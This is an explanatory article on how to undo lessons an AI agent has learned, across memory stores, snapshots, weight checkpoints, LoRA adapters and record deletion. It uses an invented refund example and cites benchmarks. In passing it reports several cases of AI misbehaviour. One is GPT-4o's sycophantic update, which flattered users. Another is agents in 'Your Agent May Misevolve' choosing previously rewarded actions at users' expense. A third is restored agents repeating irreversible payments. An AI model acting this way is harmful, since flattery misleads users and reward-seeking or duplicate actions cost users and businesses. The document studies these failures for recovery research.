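# Undoing what an AI agent has learned: memory stores, weight checkpoints and adapters

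## Where an agent keeps what it learns, and what undoing it could mean

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text, uses tools such as a search engine, an order database or an e-mail account. The model chooses a step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until the task is over. Many agents start each task with nothing saved from the last. Others keep information between tasks, such as a coding assistant that follows a project's conventions from week to week, or a customer-support agent that follows a complaint through several conversations. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies its title to systems whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions, whether or not they run around the clock.

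An agent that learns from experience will sometimes learn the wrong thing, and someone then has to remove it. This is fairly easy on the day of the mistake. A month later, the agent may have written summaries, revised its procedures or trained its model further based on the bad lesson, and it is much less clear that anyone can cleanly undo the resulting behaviour. Research has concentrated on storing and retrieving what agents learn. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified by operation, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 200 with writing it and only 27 with any means of rolling it back. The discussion below starts with the bluntest remedy, going back to a saved copy. It then covers deleting and repairing single memories, the small detachable sets of weights known as adapters, the model's own weights, and finally lessons that have spread across several of these.

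### A wrong rule about refunds

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle customer complaints and lets it refund any faulty item without approval. On day 3, a $60 refund goes through at once, but a manager who happens to be watching the conversation approves a $140 refund herself. The agent wrongly concludes from these two cases that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval. From then on, it passes every refund over $100 to a manager, and customers have to wait.

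By day 30 the agent has written weekly summaries that repeat the rule, a refund procedure that includes the manager check, and dozens of case notes such as "over $100, escalated". Over the same weeks it has also learned many true things, such as that one courier's tracking page runs a day behind and that a certain kettle ships with the wrong lid.

The example is invented, but researchers have described similar cases. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. They also wrote past experiences for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. Because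 the researchers wrote those experiences by hand, the figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading memory, not how often agents form one on their own. In one scenario from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a collection of tests for harmful memories, a remark from an internet forum becomes a standing procedure to automatically decline refund-only requests from customers who have returned more than 15% of past orders.

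### Text outside the model: the memory store

A memory store is a collection of records outside the model, usually plain text. After a task the agent writes a record. When a new task arrives, the agent turns it into a search query, and a search program retrieves the records that fit best and copies them into the model's context window, the stretch of text the model works from at that moment. The model reads them along with the customer's message and answers. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for this, which in shortened form is

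y ~ f_θ(o ⊕ ψ(M; q))

Here o is the incoming message, M the store, q the query, ψ(M; q) what the search returns, ⊕ the joining of the two, θ the model's weights, and y the answer. An agent that learns by taking notes changes M but not θ, so a record affects an answer only when the search returns it. The context window is also a kind of memory, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classes as working memory, alongside the weights and the external store. It does not outlast the session, so a lasting lesson has to be stored elsewhere.

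A memory store is appealing partly because it works with very little data. *Memento-Skills* (2026) opens with a dialogue in which an engineer proposes training a model on the roughly 200 support tickets it got wrong. A colleague objects that the model would overfit, memorising those tickets and learning nothing general, and instead draws a loop in which the agent reads from memory, acts, gets feedback and writes to memory.

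In the store, the refund lesson from day 3 is one line of text: "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval." The summaries, the procedure and the case notes in which the agent applied the rule are derived memories, which are records the agent produced from earlier records. Anyone can open the store and read them, but unless the agent kept a log, a reader can't tell which of them came from the day 3 line and which would be there anyway. A record's provenance is a log of the records, observations and outputs behind it. A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole store at one moment.

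### Numbers inside the model: full weight training

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns input into output. Training changes them in small steps. The training program runs an example through the model and computes the loss, a measure of how far the output lies from the desired one. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

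w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

The constant η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. If the shop trains its model every night on the day's conversations, the update after day 3 makes a reply such as "let me check with my manager" slightly more probable after a large refund request. The lesson exists only as that shift in probability. No single weight contains the rule, so searching the weights for the word "manager" won't find it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point with the example of locating a user's birthday in the weights. It gives this opacity, the difficulty of deletion and the cost of updates as the reasons most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

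Many lessons also share the same weights, so a training step that improves the model's answers about refunds also changes numbers that help produce its answers about couriers. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much damage this can do. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions. Its score there fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights. It fell by 11% with a method that taught the model as much but changed only a few slots in a large lookup table inside it. The experiment measured how new lessons overwrite old knowledge, but removing a lesson carries a similar risk, because a change large enough to erase the refund rule may disturb whatever else uses those weights.

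The order of training also matters, because the gradient in the formula depends on w_old, the weights left by the previous step. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that every update after a given example therefore depends implicitly on that example. By day 30 the shop has trained its model for 27 more nights, each time starting from weights that day 3 had already changed. It has also trained on conversations in which the agent was sending people to a manager.

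A team can guard against unwanted changes to a model's weights by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. To resume training exactly, it must also save the internal state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses running averages of earlier gradients to set the size of each step. Without a checkpoint from before the lesson, Bourtoule and colleagues see no practical way to undo it except to retrain from scratch, because one example's influence on the finished weights can't be calculated efficiently. A team with a checkpoint can roll back its weights, but it can't remove one lesson and keep the others learned since the checkpoint. Ding and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difference when they say that a written lesson can be deleted, attributed and rolled back, while a weight change that carries the same know-how cannot.

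### A detachable set of weights: the adapter

An adapter is a small set of extra weights which developers train while the original model stays frozen. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the usual kind; the name is short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big rectangular tables of numbers. Take one of them, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Full training would alter all d × k entries. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

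W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d and k. In practice, a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA. In GPT-3, where d can be 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two may be enough. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank two have 49,152 in total. Training updates only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero, and adding a new adapter doesn't change the model's behavior. In one configuration, the trained adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

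If the shop trains an adapter every night and leaves the base model alone, the refund rule ends up in A and B. It is as spread out and unreadable there as it would be in the full weights, but W₀ holds no trace of it. This is why *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes adapters as a modular and reversible form of memory. That reversibility applies to the adapter as a whole, so removing it to undo the refund rule would also remove the lessons about the courier and the kettle, which went into the same A and B. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) notes that a change to these matrices affects how the model represents every token (a word or word-piece), so lessons inside one adapter interfere with each other. The trivia experiment supports this, since the score on the separate questions still fell by 71% with LoRA.

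### Four things "undone" can mean

Now it is day 30, and the shop has noticed the rule. If its engineers report that they have undone the lesson, they may mean any of the following, which run from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The stored item is gone.
2. The system is back in an earlier state.
3. The unwanted behaviour no longer appears in tests.
4. The agent matches the never-exposed agent: the one that would exist had the experience never happened and the rest of its learning gone ahead.

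Deleting the day 3 line from the memory store achieves only the first. The refund procedure still contains the manager check, so the agent still escalates. The store has not returned to an earlier state either, because it did not hold the procedure without the line on any previous day. Deleting a record does even less when the agent has learned through its weights. The engineers can erase the $140 conversation from their training archive, but every number in the model stays the same. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make the general point that removing a source record or an item from memory does not by itself show that its influence has left whatever depends on it.

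Restoring an earlier state may not remove the behaviour either. Suppose the engineers find the rule in a summary from day 11, assume it started there and restore the snapshot from day 10. The restore succeeds, but the rule returns because the line from day 3 was already in the store. Even restoring the snapshot from day 2 may not be enough. If the case notes are in the shop's ticket system, outside the store, the agent will eventually look up an old complaint, read "over $100, escalated", and learn the behaviour again.

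Suppose the engineers also deal with the ticket system and restore the agent to its day 2 state. The agent now pays out $140 without hesitation and passes every refund test they can think of. But it has lost 27 days of good learning, from day 4 to day 30, including what it learned about the courier and the kettle. The never-exposed agent of day 30 would know about both, so the restored agent matches the never-exposed agent only as it was on day 2.

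The engineers could also make the opposite mistake, keeping everything and adding an instruction to approve refunds without a manager. The agent would pass the tests but miss the standard, because the old procedure would still be in the store. A customer who wants $140 in store credit, which no test covered, may still have to wait for a manager. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the influence behind it recoverable.

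### The never-exposed agent as the standard

The fourth meaning comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to change a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Let d be the unwanted example and D the rest of the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues count unlearning as successful if training on D together with d, and then unlearning d, produces the same distribution of models as training on D alone. They compare distributions because training involves chance. The program shuffles its data, and two runs on identical data end with different weights, so the definition does not require the repaired weights to equal any particular set of numbers. Good answers are not enough to meet it, however. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not mean the distributions are equal, so passing a test does not prove that the undo was perfect,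 although a test can reveal that it failed.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, apply the idea to agents with memory stores. For each of many invented secrets, they create two versions of an agent with the same model and background records. One receives the secret, builds its memory and then deletes the source record. The other receives a neutral message at the same point and goes through the same steps. If the first can still produce the secret and the second cannot, the exposure is the cause. In the shop example, the second agent would have handled a question about delivery times on day 3 instead of the $140 refund.

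For an agent that acts on the world, the twin is harder to define than this suggests. The twin would have paid a certain customer on day 5, and that customer would never have sent the angry follow-up from which the real agent learned to apologise. It is unclear whether the twin should get the follow-up anyway. Xu and colleagues propose replaying the history without the event, holding other inputs fixed where feasible, and stating openly which events the replay can include. For the shop, a reasonable choice is to keep every customer's opening message the same and let the agent's replies and records change. A different choice would give a slightly different never-exposed agent.

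Matching the twin also does not guarantee good behaviour. The twin might have drawn the same false rule from another ticket on day 12, in which case a perfect undo of day 3 still leaves the shop with slow refunds. A shop that cares only about prompt refunds may be content with the third meaning. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly concede that their guarantee is far stricter than needed to repair poisoning, where an attacker plants bad training data. Matching the twin is still the more useful standard for comparing methods, because an undo can leave some of the bad lesson behind or remove good learning along with it, and a test of refunds will detect only the first failure.

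## Restoring a whole earlier state: memory snapshots and weight checkpoints

A team that returns an agent to a snapshot or checkpoint from before a bad lesson doesn't have to work out which records or weights hold the lesson. The method therefore works equally well whether the lesson is stored as readable text or unreadable numbers. However, the agent also loses everything else it has learned since the copy was made.

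### A snapshot at every write

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built this kind of undo for agents that run on Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework. Their program sits between the agent and its memory store. Whenever the agent writes a memory, ChronoMem takes four steps in one database transaction, so that either all of them happen or none does:

1. It appends the write to a log as a numbered, dated event, and it never edits earlier events.
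2. It saves a snapshot of the whole store as it stands after that event.
3. It stores a short description of the new version: what changed, a summary in plain language, the type of change and the time.
4. It moves a pointer, called HEAD as in the version-control program Git, to the new version.

Replaying the log from the start would rebuild any earlier state. Saving the snapshots as well takes more storage but makes a restore fast.

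Every read goes through HEAD. To take the shop's agent back to day 2, ChronoMem loads that day's snapshot, restores its contents to the store and points HEAD at it. A search for "refund over $100" then covers only records that existed on day 2. The false rule is gone, along with the weekly summaries and the refund procedure that repeated it. The engineers don't need a provenance log, because anything the agent derived from the day 3 line must have been written after it.

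The notes about the courier and the kettle are also newer, so they disappear too. ChronoMem then deletes every version after the one it restored, to keep the history in a single line. Su and colleagues compare this to a Git reset and list the lack of branches as a limitation. A shop using ChronoMem would be wise to copy the day 30 store somewhere else before restoring. If the agent searches its memory through a separate index, ChronoMem updates that index only after the transaction, on a best-effort basis. If that update fails, the index could still hold entries from the discarded weeks.

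### Finding the version to go back to

An engineer who knows the version number can give it to ChronoMem directly, and the restore is then deterministic. Su and colleagues also wanted users to be able to ask in ordinary language, for example to return to the time before a conversation about a trip to Paris. ChronoMem ranks the version descriptions twice, once by the words they share with the request and once by similarity of meaning. It merges the two rankings with a score:

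score(v) = 1 / (k + rank by words) + 1 / (k + rank by meaning)

The constant k is usually 60. A version that ranks high in both lists comes first overall. Another model then compares the request with each of the top candidates and picks one.

To test this, Su and colleagues adapted two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. They wrote requests such as "undo the update about" some fact, allowed no dates or version numbers in them, and had a language model rephrase them. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem picked exactly the right version 20.5% of the time, versus 12.0% for the merged ranking alone. The right version was among its top five candidates 38.9% of the time. On MemoryAgentBench, it picked the right version 33.4% of the time according to the paper's table, or 39.4% according to its text.

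These figures are low for an operation that deletes everything after its target. On LoCoMo, about four requests in five would have restored the wrong version. A version that is too late still contains the bad record, and one that is too early needlessly loses good learning. Showing the user the top few candidates and asking for confirmation would be safer. The shop's engineers can avoid guessing by searching the event log for the first write that mentions a manager's approval.

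### Whether the agent then behaves as it did before

Su and colleagues also tested behaviour after a restore. They first gave the agent a whole conversation, including later updates, then restored an earlier version and asked about the state of things at that point. They compared this with three approaches that restore nothing: only telling the model to answer as if it had gone back, giving it the same instruction along with the full history, and searching the history for relevant passages. The ranges below cover three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

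| Method | LoCoMo (F1) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.9–2.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Instruction with full history | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Search, no restore | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem restore | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

The models in the first row probably scored near zero because they lacked the facts they needed. With the full history attached, the same instruction produced much higher scores. Su and colleagues instead read the near-zero scores as a sign that a model can't ignore what it has already seen. Search without a restore is a fairer comparison. ChronoMem beat it by roughly 7 to 12 points on LoCoMo and 14 to 21 on MemoryAgentBench. Its advantage in writing LoCoMo summaries was smaller, with scores of 0.17 to 0.25 against 0.14 to 0.21 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap.

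The experiment supports the claim that restoring the store works better than asking the model to disregard part of it. It doesn't show how often later facts still leaked into the answers, because the published results include only correctness scores. The test also treats all later information as unwanted. An agent that dropped the false refund rule but still knew about the courier would get no credit for that knowledge, although the never-exposed agent would have it too.

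### What current products offer

Commercial services mostly keep versions of single memories. Developers who use Claude Managed Agents can return to an earlier version of what an agent has stored, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a store holds up to 2,000 text documents, and that every change to a document creates a version that cannot be edited later, except to redact sensitive content. No single command restores an old version, so developers fetch it and write its text back into the document.

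To return the whole store to day 2, the shop would have to repeat this for every document changed after that day and delete every document the agent had created since. If it missed some, the store would hold a mixture of old and new text that had not existed on any day. Su and colleagues chose whole-store snapshots partly to avoid such mixtures. One advantage of Anthropic's procedure over ChronoMem's is that writing the old text back creates a new version, so the day 30 text stays in the history and the shop can still consult it.

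Anthropic keeps versions in that history for 30 days, and only the recent ones for longer. On day 30, a version from day 2 is 28 days old, so the shop has about two days left to retrieve it unless it has already exported a copy.

According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI service also keeps revisions of individual memories, and a developer restores one by giving its identifier. The Agent Development Kit has its own rewind command, but it covers a single session and doesn't change data that belongs to the user or the whole application. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists version history among the controls for saved memories on some plans, but doesn't describe how a restore would work.

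### What a checkpoint has to contain

If a model only has to answer customers, restoring its weights is enough. The optimizer's saved state matters once the model is to go on learning. Adam, an optimizer in wide use for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients g and one of their squares:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − η m / √v

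Common settings are 0.9 and 0.999. Adam also adds a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero. Because both averages start at zero, Adam scales them up early in training, which requires a count of the steps taken so far.

Suppose two copies of a model have identical weights, one of which is 1, and the learning rate η is 0.01. The next training example gives that weight a gradient of 0.1 in both copies. In the first copy, the gradients for this weight have long been close to −0.1, so m is −0.1 and v is 0.01. The new m is −0.08, and the weight rises to 1.008. The second copy has a fresh optimizer. After the early-training correction, its m is 0.1 and its v is 0.01, so the weight falls to 0.99. Before this step, the two copies would have given every customer the same answers, but the same conversation moves the weight in opposite directions because their optimizer states differ.

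The averages can carry traces of the unwanted lesson. If the shop restores the weights from day 2 but keeps the optimizer state from day 30, the first updates will depend partly on gradients from the weeks it meant to discard. The trace in m fades within about a hundred steps, while about 90% of the trace in v remains at that point. A fresh optimizer has no such trace, but it won't reproduce the path the model would have taken from day 2.

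To resume training identically, a checkpoint must also record the current position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the shuffled training data. Even then, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences grow with training unless the software fixes the order. Full checkpoints are also large. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Adam's two averages at four bytes each add 1,400 gigabytes to the 350 gigabytes of weights.

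### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a restore of this kind. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm but left the new weights in place. On Monday OpenAI began moving all traffic back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

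Restoring the previous version removed the flattery along with every other change in the update. OpenAI makes such an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. This one included candidate improvements in how the model used feedback from users, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them later returned. When it published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company was still testing new fixes, so the old version served as a stopgap.

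OpenAI also restored only the model. Users kept their conversations from those days, and neither statement mentions any change to the memories ChatGPT had saved from them. OpenAI had seen some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Restoring the previous version was reasonable here because OpenAI still had it and noticed the problem within days, when very little good learning had built up on top of the bad update. The shop is in a much worse position on day 30.

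### Exact about the state, blunt about time

Both methods copy saved data back without estimating what the bad experience changed. They therefore restore the saved part of the agent exactly, but they also erase all later learning stored in that part.

The size of the loss depends on two delays. The first runs from the last clean copy to the bad lesson, and more frequent saving shortens it. If the shop saves its agent only every seven days, starting on day 0, undoing day 3 means going back to day 0 and losing days 1 and 2 as well. The second delay runs from the bad lesson to its discovery, and only closer monitoring shortens it.

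Frequent saving takes far less storage for text than for model weights. If an agent writes 2,000 one-kilobyte records and saves the whole store after every write, the snapshots will contain about two million record copies, or two gigabytes in total. A single copy of GPT-3's weights takes up 175 times as much space.

A memory restore is also easier to partly reverse. If the shop has kept a copy of the day 30 store, someone can find the courier note and put it back in a minute. The day 30 weights contain no separate courier note to copy, so the restored model would have to learn about the courier again from the original conversations.

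| | Memory snapshot | Weight checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What comes back exactly | Every record in the store | Every weight in the model |
| What else must match for learning to resume as before | The search index and the model that reads the records | Optimizer state, learning-rate schedule, random-number state and place in the data |
| How often a team can afford to save | After every write | Much less often for a large model |
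| Good lessons learned since | Lost, but people can copy them back from a saved later store | Lost until the model trains on them again |

### What a restore leaves behind

Restoring either the memory store or the weights leaves the other unchanged. Information also collects outside both. Ding and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, embeddings (the numerical versions of records that a search program compares), cached prompts, shared memories and stored skills. If an engineer once pasted the refund rule into the agent's system prompt, a restore to day 2 won't remove it.

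The agent can relearn the lesson from any of these copies. In ChatGPT, remembered information may be stored in saved memories, a memory summary, past chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI warns that if users turn memory off and then back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history. Even if an earlier list of saved memories were restored, ChatGPT could relearn the lesson from those chats, just as the shop's agent could when it looks up its old tickets.

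Several agents can use one store on Anthropic's service, so restoring it can remove too little or too much. If the shop's delivery agent has copied the refund rule into its own store, restoring the shared store won't remove that copy. But the restore will delete whatever the delivery agent wrote in the shared store after day 2, even though nobody had complained about that agent.

An agent's actions are the hardest thing to undo. Ding and colleagues divide rollback into three kinds. Internal-state rollback returns something the agent has stored to an earlier state, which is all a snapshot or checkpoint can do. Workflow rollback handles a task that has stopped halfway. For example, if the agent reserves a replacement kettle but then fails to issue the return label, the program cancels the reservation. External-effect rollback tries to reverse something that has already happened in the outside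 world, such as a payment, but some effects can't be reversed, such as the weeks customers spent waiting for a manager.

Ding and colleagues found 27 works with any rollback mechanism, but that count covers all three kinds, so fewer than 27 can undo an external effect. The count is also an estimate. When a second person independently classified a sample of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. Ding and colleagues also found no work in their collection that reports how often recovery succeeds after a memory becomes faulty, or what resources it requires.

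A restore can cause new harm because it erases the agent's knowledge of what it has already done. In *ACRFence* (2026), the agent repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint from just before the action, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. A repeated payment can carry a new reference number, which keeps the payment service from detecting the duplicate. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes how some recovery systems prevent this by giving the restored agent a stored response for each action it has already completed. The list of completed actions must therefore be kept outside the state that the restore rewinds. If the shop's only record of an $80 refund from day 9 is in the agent's memory, and the customer writes again after the restore, the agent may well pay a second time.

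## Deleting one memory record, and what survives the deletion

When an agent learns only through its memory store, deleting a record looks like the cleanest way to undo something it learned. The model's weights never changed, and the search can't return a record that is gone. Deleting the day 3 line about refunds also keeps the notes on the courier and the kettle, which returning to day 2 would erase.

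This reasoning holds for the record itself, as long as the shop hasn't also trained its model on the same conversations. But the record's content can survive the deletion in two ways. The agent may have copied it into derived memories, such as the refund procedure with its manager check, or may be able to infer it from other records that weren't derived from the deleted one. An agent never exposed to the deleted record would have none of the copies but could draw the same inference from the other records, so in the
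second case it is less clear that the deletion has failed.

### How copies build up

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) explains that in memory programs such as mem0, the model sees related old memories when it writes new ones. The model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation in the LoCoMo collection. Any of these memories may paraphrase a message or repeat a detail from an older summary, and the store cannot detect either.

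A copy can also state a claim more confidently than its source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. Deleting the record of an offhand remark can therefore leave behind a copy that states it as a firm rule.

Databases keep further copies of a deleted record. Deleted rows remain in unused parts of the database file, old entries stay in search indexes, and backups made before the deletion still contain the record. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 2.2.1 and found that it writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. An agent doesn't normally search these places, so these copies matter more for privacy than for the agent's behaviour. But restoring an old snapshot brings the deleted record back into use,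 so Lin, Hao and colleagues require a restore to reapply every deletion still in force.

### A test with never-exposed twins

Saleh and colleagues used their pairs of exposed and never-exposed agents to measure how often copied content survives. Each of the two test sets contains 200 secrets, which are invented codes belonging to invented people. The second set uses names and sentence patterns that the researchers held back during development.

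Each agent has either flat or hierarchical memory. Flat memory contains only the original records. Hierarchical memory adds a summary, which the benchmark program writes before the deletion by simply joining the text of the records, so the summary repeats the secret verbatim. The program then deletes the source record, checks that it is gone and leaves the summary alone. Finally, it gives the model everything left in memory and asks directly for the secret.

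Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recovered no secrets with flat memory. With hierarchical memory, it recovered 68% of them in the first test set and 64% in the second. The never-exposed twins recovered none in either set.

Those averages combine two very different results. A quarter of the secrets were split across several records, and the model recovered none of them. It recovered 136 of the other 150 in the first set and 128 of 150 in the second, which is unsurprising because a model that can read the answer in its context will usually give it. Every deletion had still succeeded as a storage operation.

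The zero for secrets in pieces depended on how the researchers had written those cases. In a further experiment, they used codes made up of a region, a code word and a number, stored each part in a separate labelled record, and supplied the rule for joining them. The complete code appeared nowhere in memory, so a search for the deleted text would have found nothing. Qwen and two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, still rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no model recovered a full code, although in the first test set Qwen still gave the region in 93 of 104 cases and the code word in 93 of 104.

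An agent can also make new copies of a deleted secret from one that survived. In another experiment, Qwen had recovered 76 secrets after their deletion. In a fresh session, it repeated 64 of them if its memory had been left unchanged, and all 76 if it had been able to write the recovered secrets back into memory. The effect was weaker or absent in the other two models. A filter that blocked the exact secret from being written back prevented new copies but didn't remove the old ones.

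### Why zero recovery is a best case

Saleh and colleagues also tried a wider deletion, which they call recorded-lineage closure. The benchmark logs the source records behind each summary. After deleting a record, the program retires every summary that drew on it and rebuilds each one from the remaining sources. It also treats the separately stored parts of a code as descendants of the deleted record. After this, no model recovered a secret in any of the settings where ordinary deletion had left one recoverable.

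The result depends on a log without gaps. The benchmark program writes the derived records itself from known sources, so its log is complete, and deleting everything on the list removes the only route the secret could have taken. Saleh and colleagues therefore call the result an "idealized structural upper bound". A working agent's log will probably miss some links. For example, the wider deletion would miss a sentence that an engineer at the shop had pasted by hand from a weekly summary into the refund procedure. It would also miss a copy of the rule that the agent had taken from earlier in a conversation, if the log covered only the records its search returned.

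Deleting the memories derived from a record can also make an agent less useful. Saleh and colleagues found no loss of usefulness in 100 test cases, but other records supported every fact those cases asked about. Ameur and colleagues built a system that treats everything the model can see as a source of what it writes. According to Lin, Hao and colleagues, forgetting 1% of conversation turns in that system erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it processed four turns at a time. Before any rebuilding, question-answering scores fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the four-turn windows. Teams that expect to delete records can limit these losses by deriving each memory from only a few turns.

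A score of zero can also result from a fault in the test. In one version of the test, Saleh and colleagues requested answers in a format that their scoring program couldn't read. Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, even though their replies in the first test set contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively.

Lin, Hao and colleagues propose that anyone claiming to have verified a deletion should state which parts of memory the claim covers, which questions the testers asked, and an upper limit, ε, on the probability that such a question exposes the content. Testers should also ask the same questions before the deletion, or ask them of a matching agent that kept the record, to show that the agent could produce the content in the first place. Saleh and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so their figures measure how much survived but not how much the deletion removed.

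### Evidence that never came from the deleted record

Even a perfect log doesn't help when the agent can infer the deleted content from records with no link to it. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life. Each secret has a disclosure, the message or messages that state it. About eight other messages support the secret without stating it, and about 27 more look relevant but aren't.

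In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that a firm the company hired belongs to the wife of its chief financial officer, or CFO. Even without the disclosure, four facts reveal the connection:

- The company hired Arden Advisory.
- Nina Shah owns Arden.
- Nina is married to Ravi Shah.
- Ravi is the CFO.

Two messages support each fact, and one of these messages supports two facts. To break the inference, the assistant must delete both messages that support any one fact. Deleting only one message for each of two facts leaves the inference intact.

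Zhang and colleagues state the general condition in terms of sets. Let D be the disclosure and X the set of deleted messages. Let 𝒮 be the collection of all minimal sets of supporting messages that are enough to imply the secret. The deletion succeeds if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

The deletion must remove the disclosure and at least one message from every sufficient set. A secret has about 16 such sets on average, but they overlap, so the deletion needs to include only three well-chosen supporting messages on average, and never more than five.

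The model then answered multiple-choice questions about each secret under two conditions. In the first, it used whatever the agent's ordinary search returned. In the second, it received every surviving record that came from the disclosure or the supporting messages, which shows what can still be worked out from the store. The ranges below cover four recent models. The simplest of the five memory designs stores and searches individual messages without summarising them.

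| What the agent deleted | Ordinary search, simplest design | All surviving evidence, simplest design | All surviving evidence, five designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91–95% | 100% | 94–100% |
| The disclosure | 57–60% | 96–99% | 85–99% |
| The disclosure and the ten messages that best match the request | 19–23% | 59–62% | 48–86% |
| The disclosure and ten messages a model picks from the best twenty | 8–11% | 41–46% | 39–76% |

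After the most careful cleanup, the simplest design would answer a user correctly only about one time in ten, so the user might reasonably conclude that it had forgotten. But when given exactly the right remaining records, the same model could work out more than four in ten of the secrets. An ordinary question won't gather exactly those records, so this second result shows what a better search or a more persistent questioner might recover, not how often ordinary use would reveal a secret.

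The cleanup fails mainly because it searches for messages that resemble the deletion request. In the CFO case, the supporting messages mention the right people and firms but are worded differently from the request. They rank between 3rd and 141st by similarity to it, behind a booking at the Arden Hotel and a note about another Nina. The top twenty matches include only two of them, which support different facts. The top thirty include a second message about the hiring, but the model doesn't delete it because it looks like a routine record. The model deletes both messages about the marriage only when it chooses from fifty matches.

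Deleting more of the same matches barely helps. On a subset of 144 secrets, with the simplest memory design and one of the models, deleting ten messages chosen from twenty matches left 52% of the secrets recoverable, and deleting all twenty left 51%. Deleting ten chosen from sixty left 40%, though on average 4.5 of those ten messages still had nothing to do with the secret.

### Whether an inference is a failed deletion

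Judged against the never-exposed agent, much of what Zhang and colleagues found is not a failure. Most of the supporting messages came before the disclosure, so they can't have been derived from it, and an agent that had never seen the disclosure would still have them. The researchers didn't run such an agent, but when they gave one model only the supporting messages, it recovered 96–99% of the secrets. A recovery rate of 85–99% after deleting the disclosure is therefore roughly what a clean undo should produce. Any further cleanup moves the agent away from the standard, since the never-exposed agent would still know about the Arden contract and the Shahs' anniversary dinner.

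Zhang and colleagues have a different aim. A user who asks an assistant to forget a diagnosis probably doesn't want the assistant to reveal it, whichever record it comes from. For that user, a deletion fails if the assistant can still work out the diagnosis. The demand is reasonable, but it concerns a fact, whereas undoing concerns an experience. Meeting it can also require deleting accurate and useful records. An instruction never to discuss the subject might do less damage, although the evidence would stay in the store.

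When independent records also support a mistaken lesson, engineers should add a correction. If an unrelated ticket from day 12 suggests the same false refund rule, deleting that ticket would falsify the shop's history. The engineers would do better to write down the actual refund policy.

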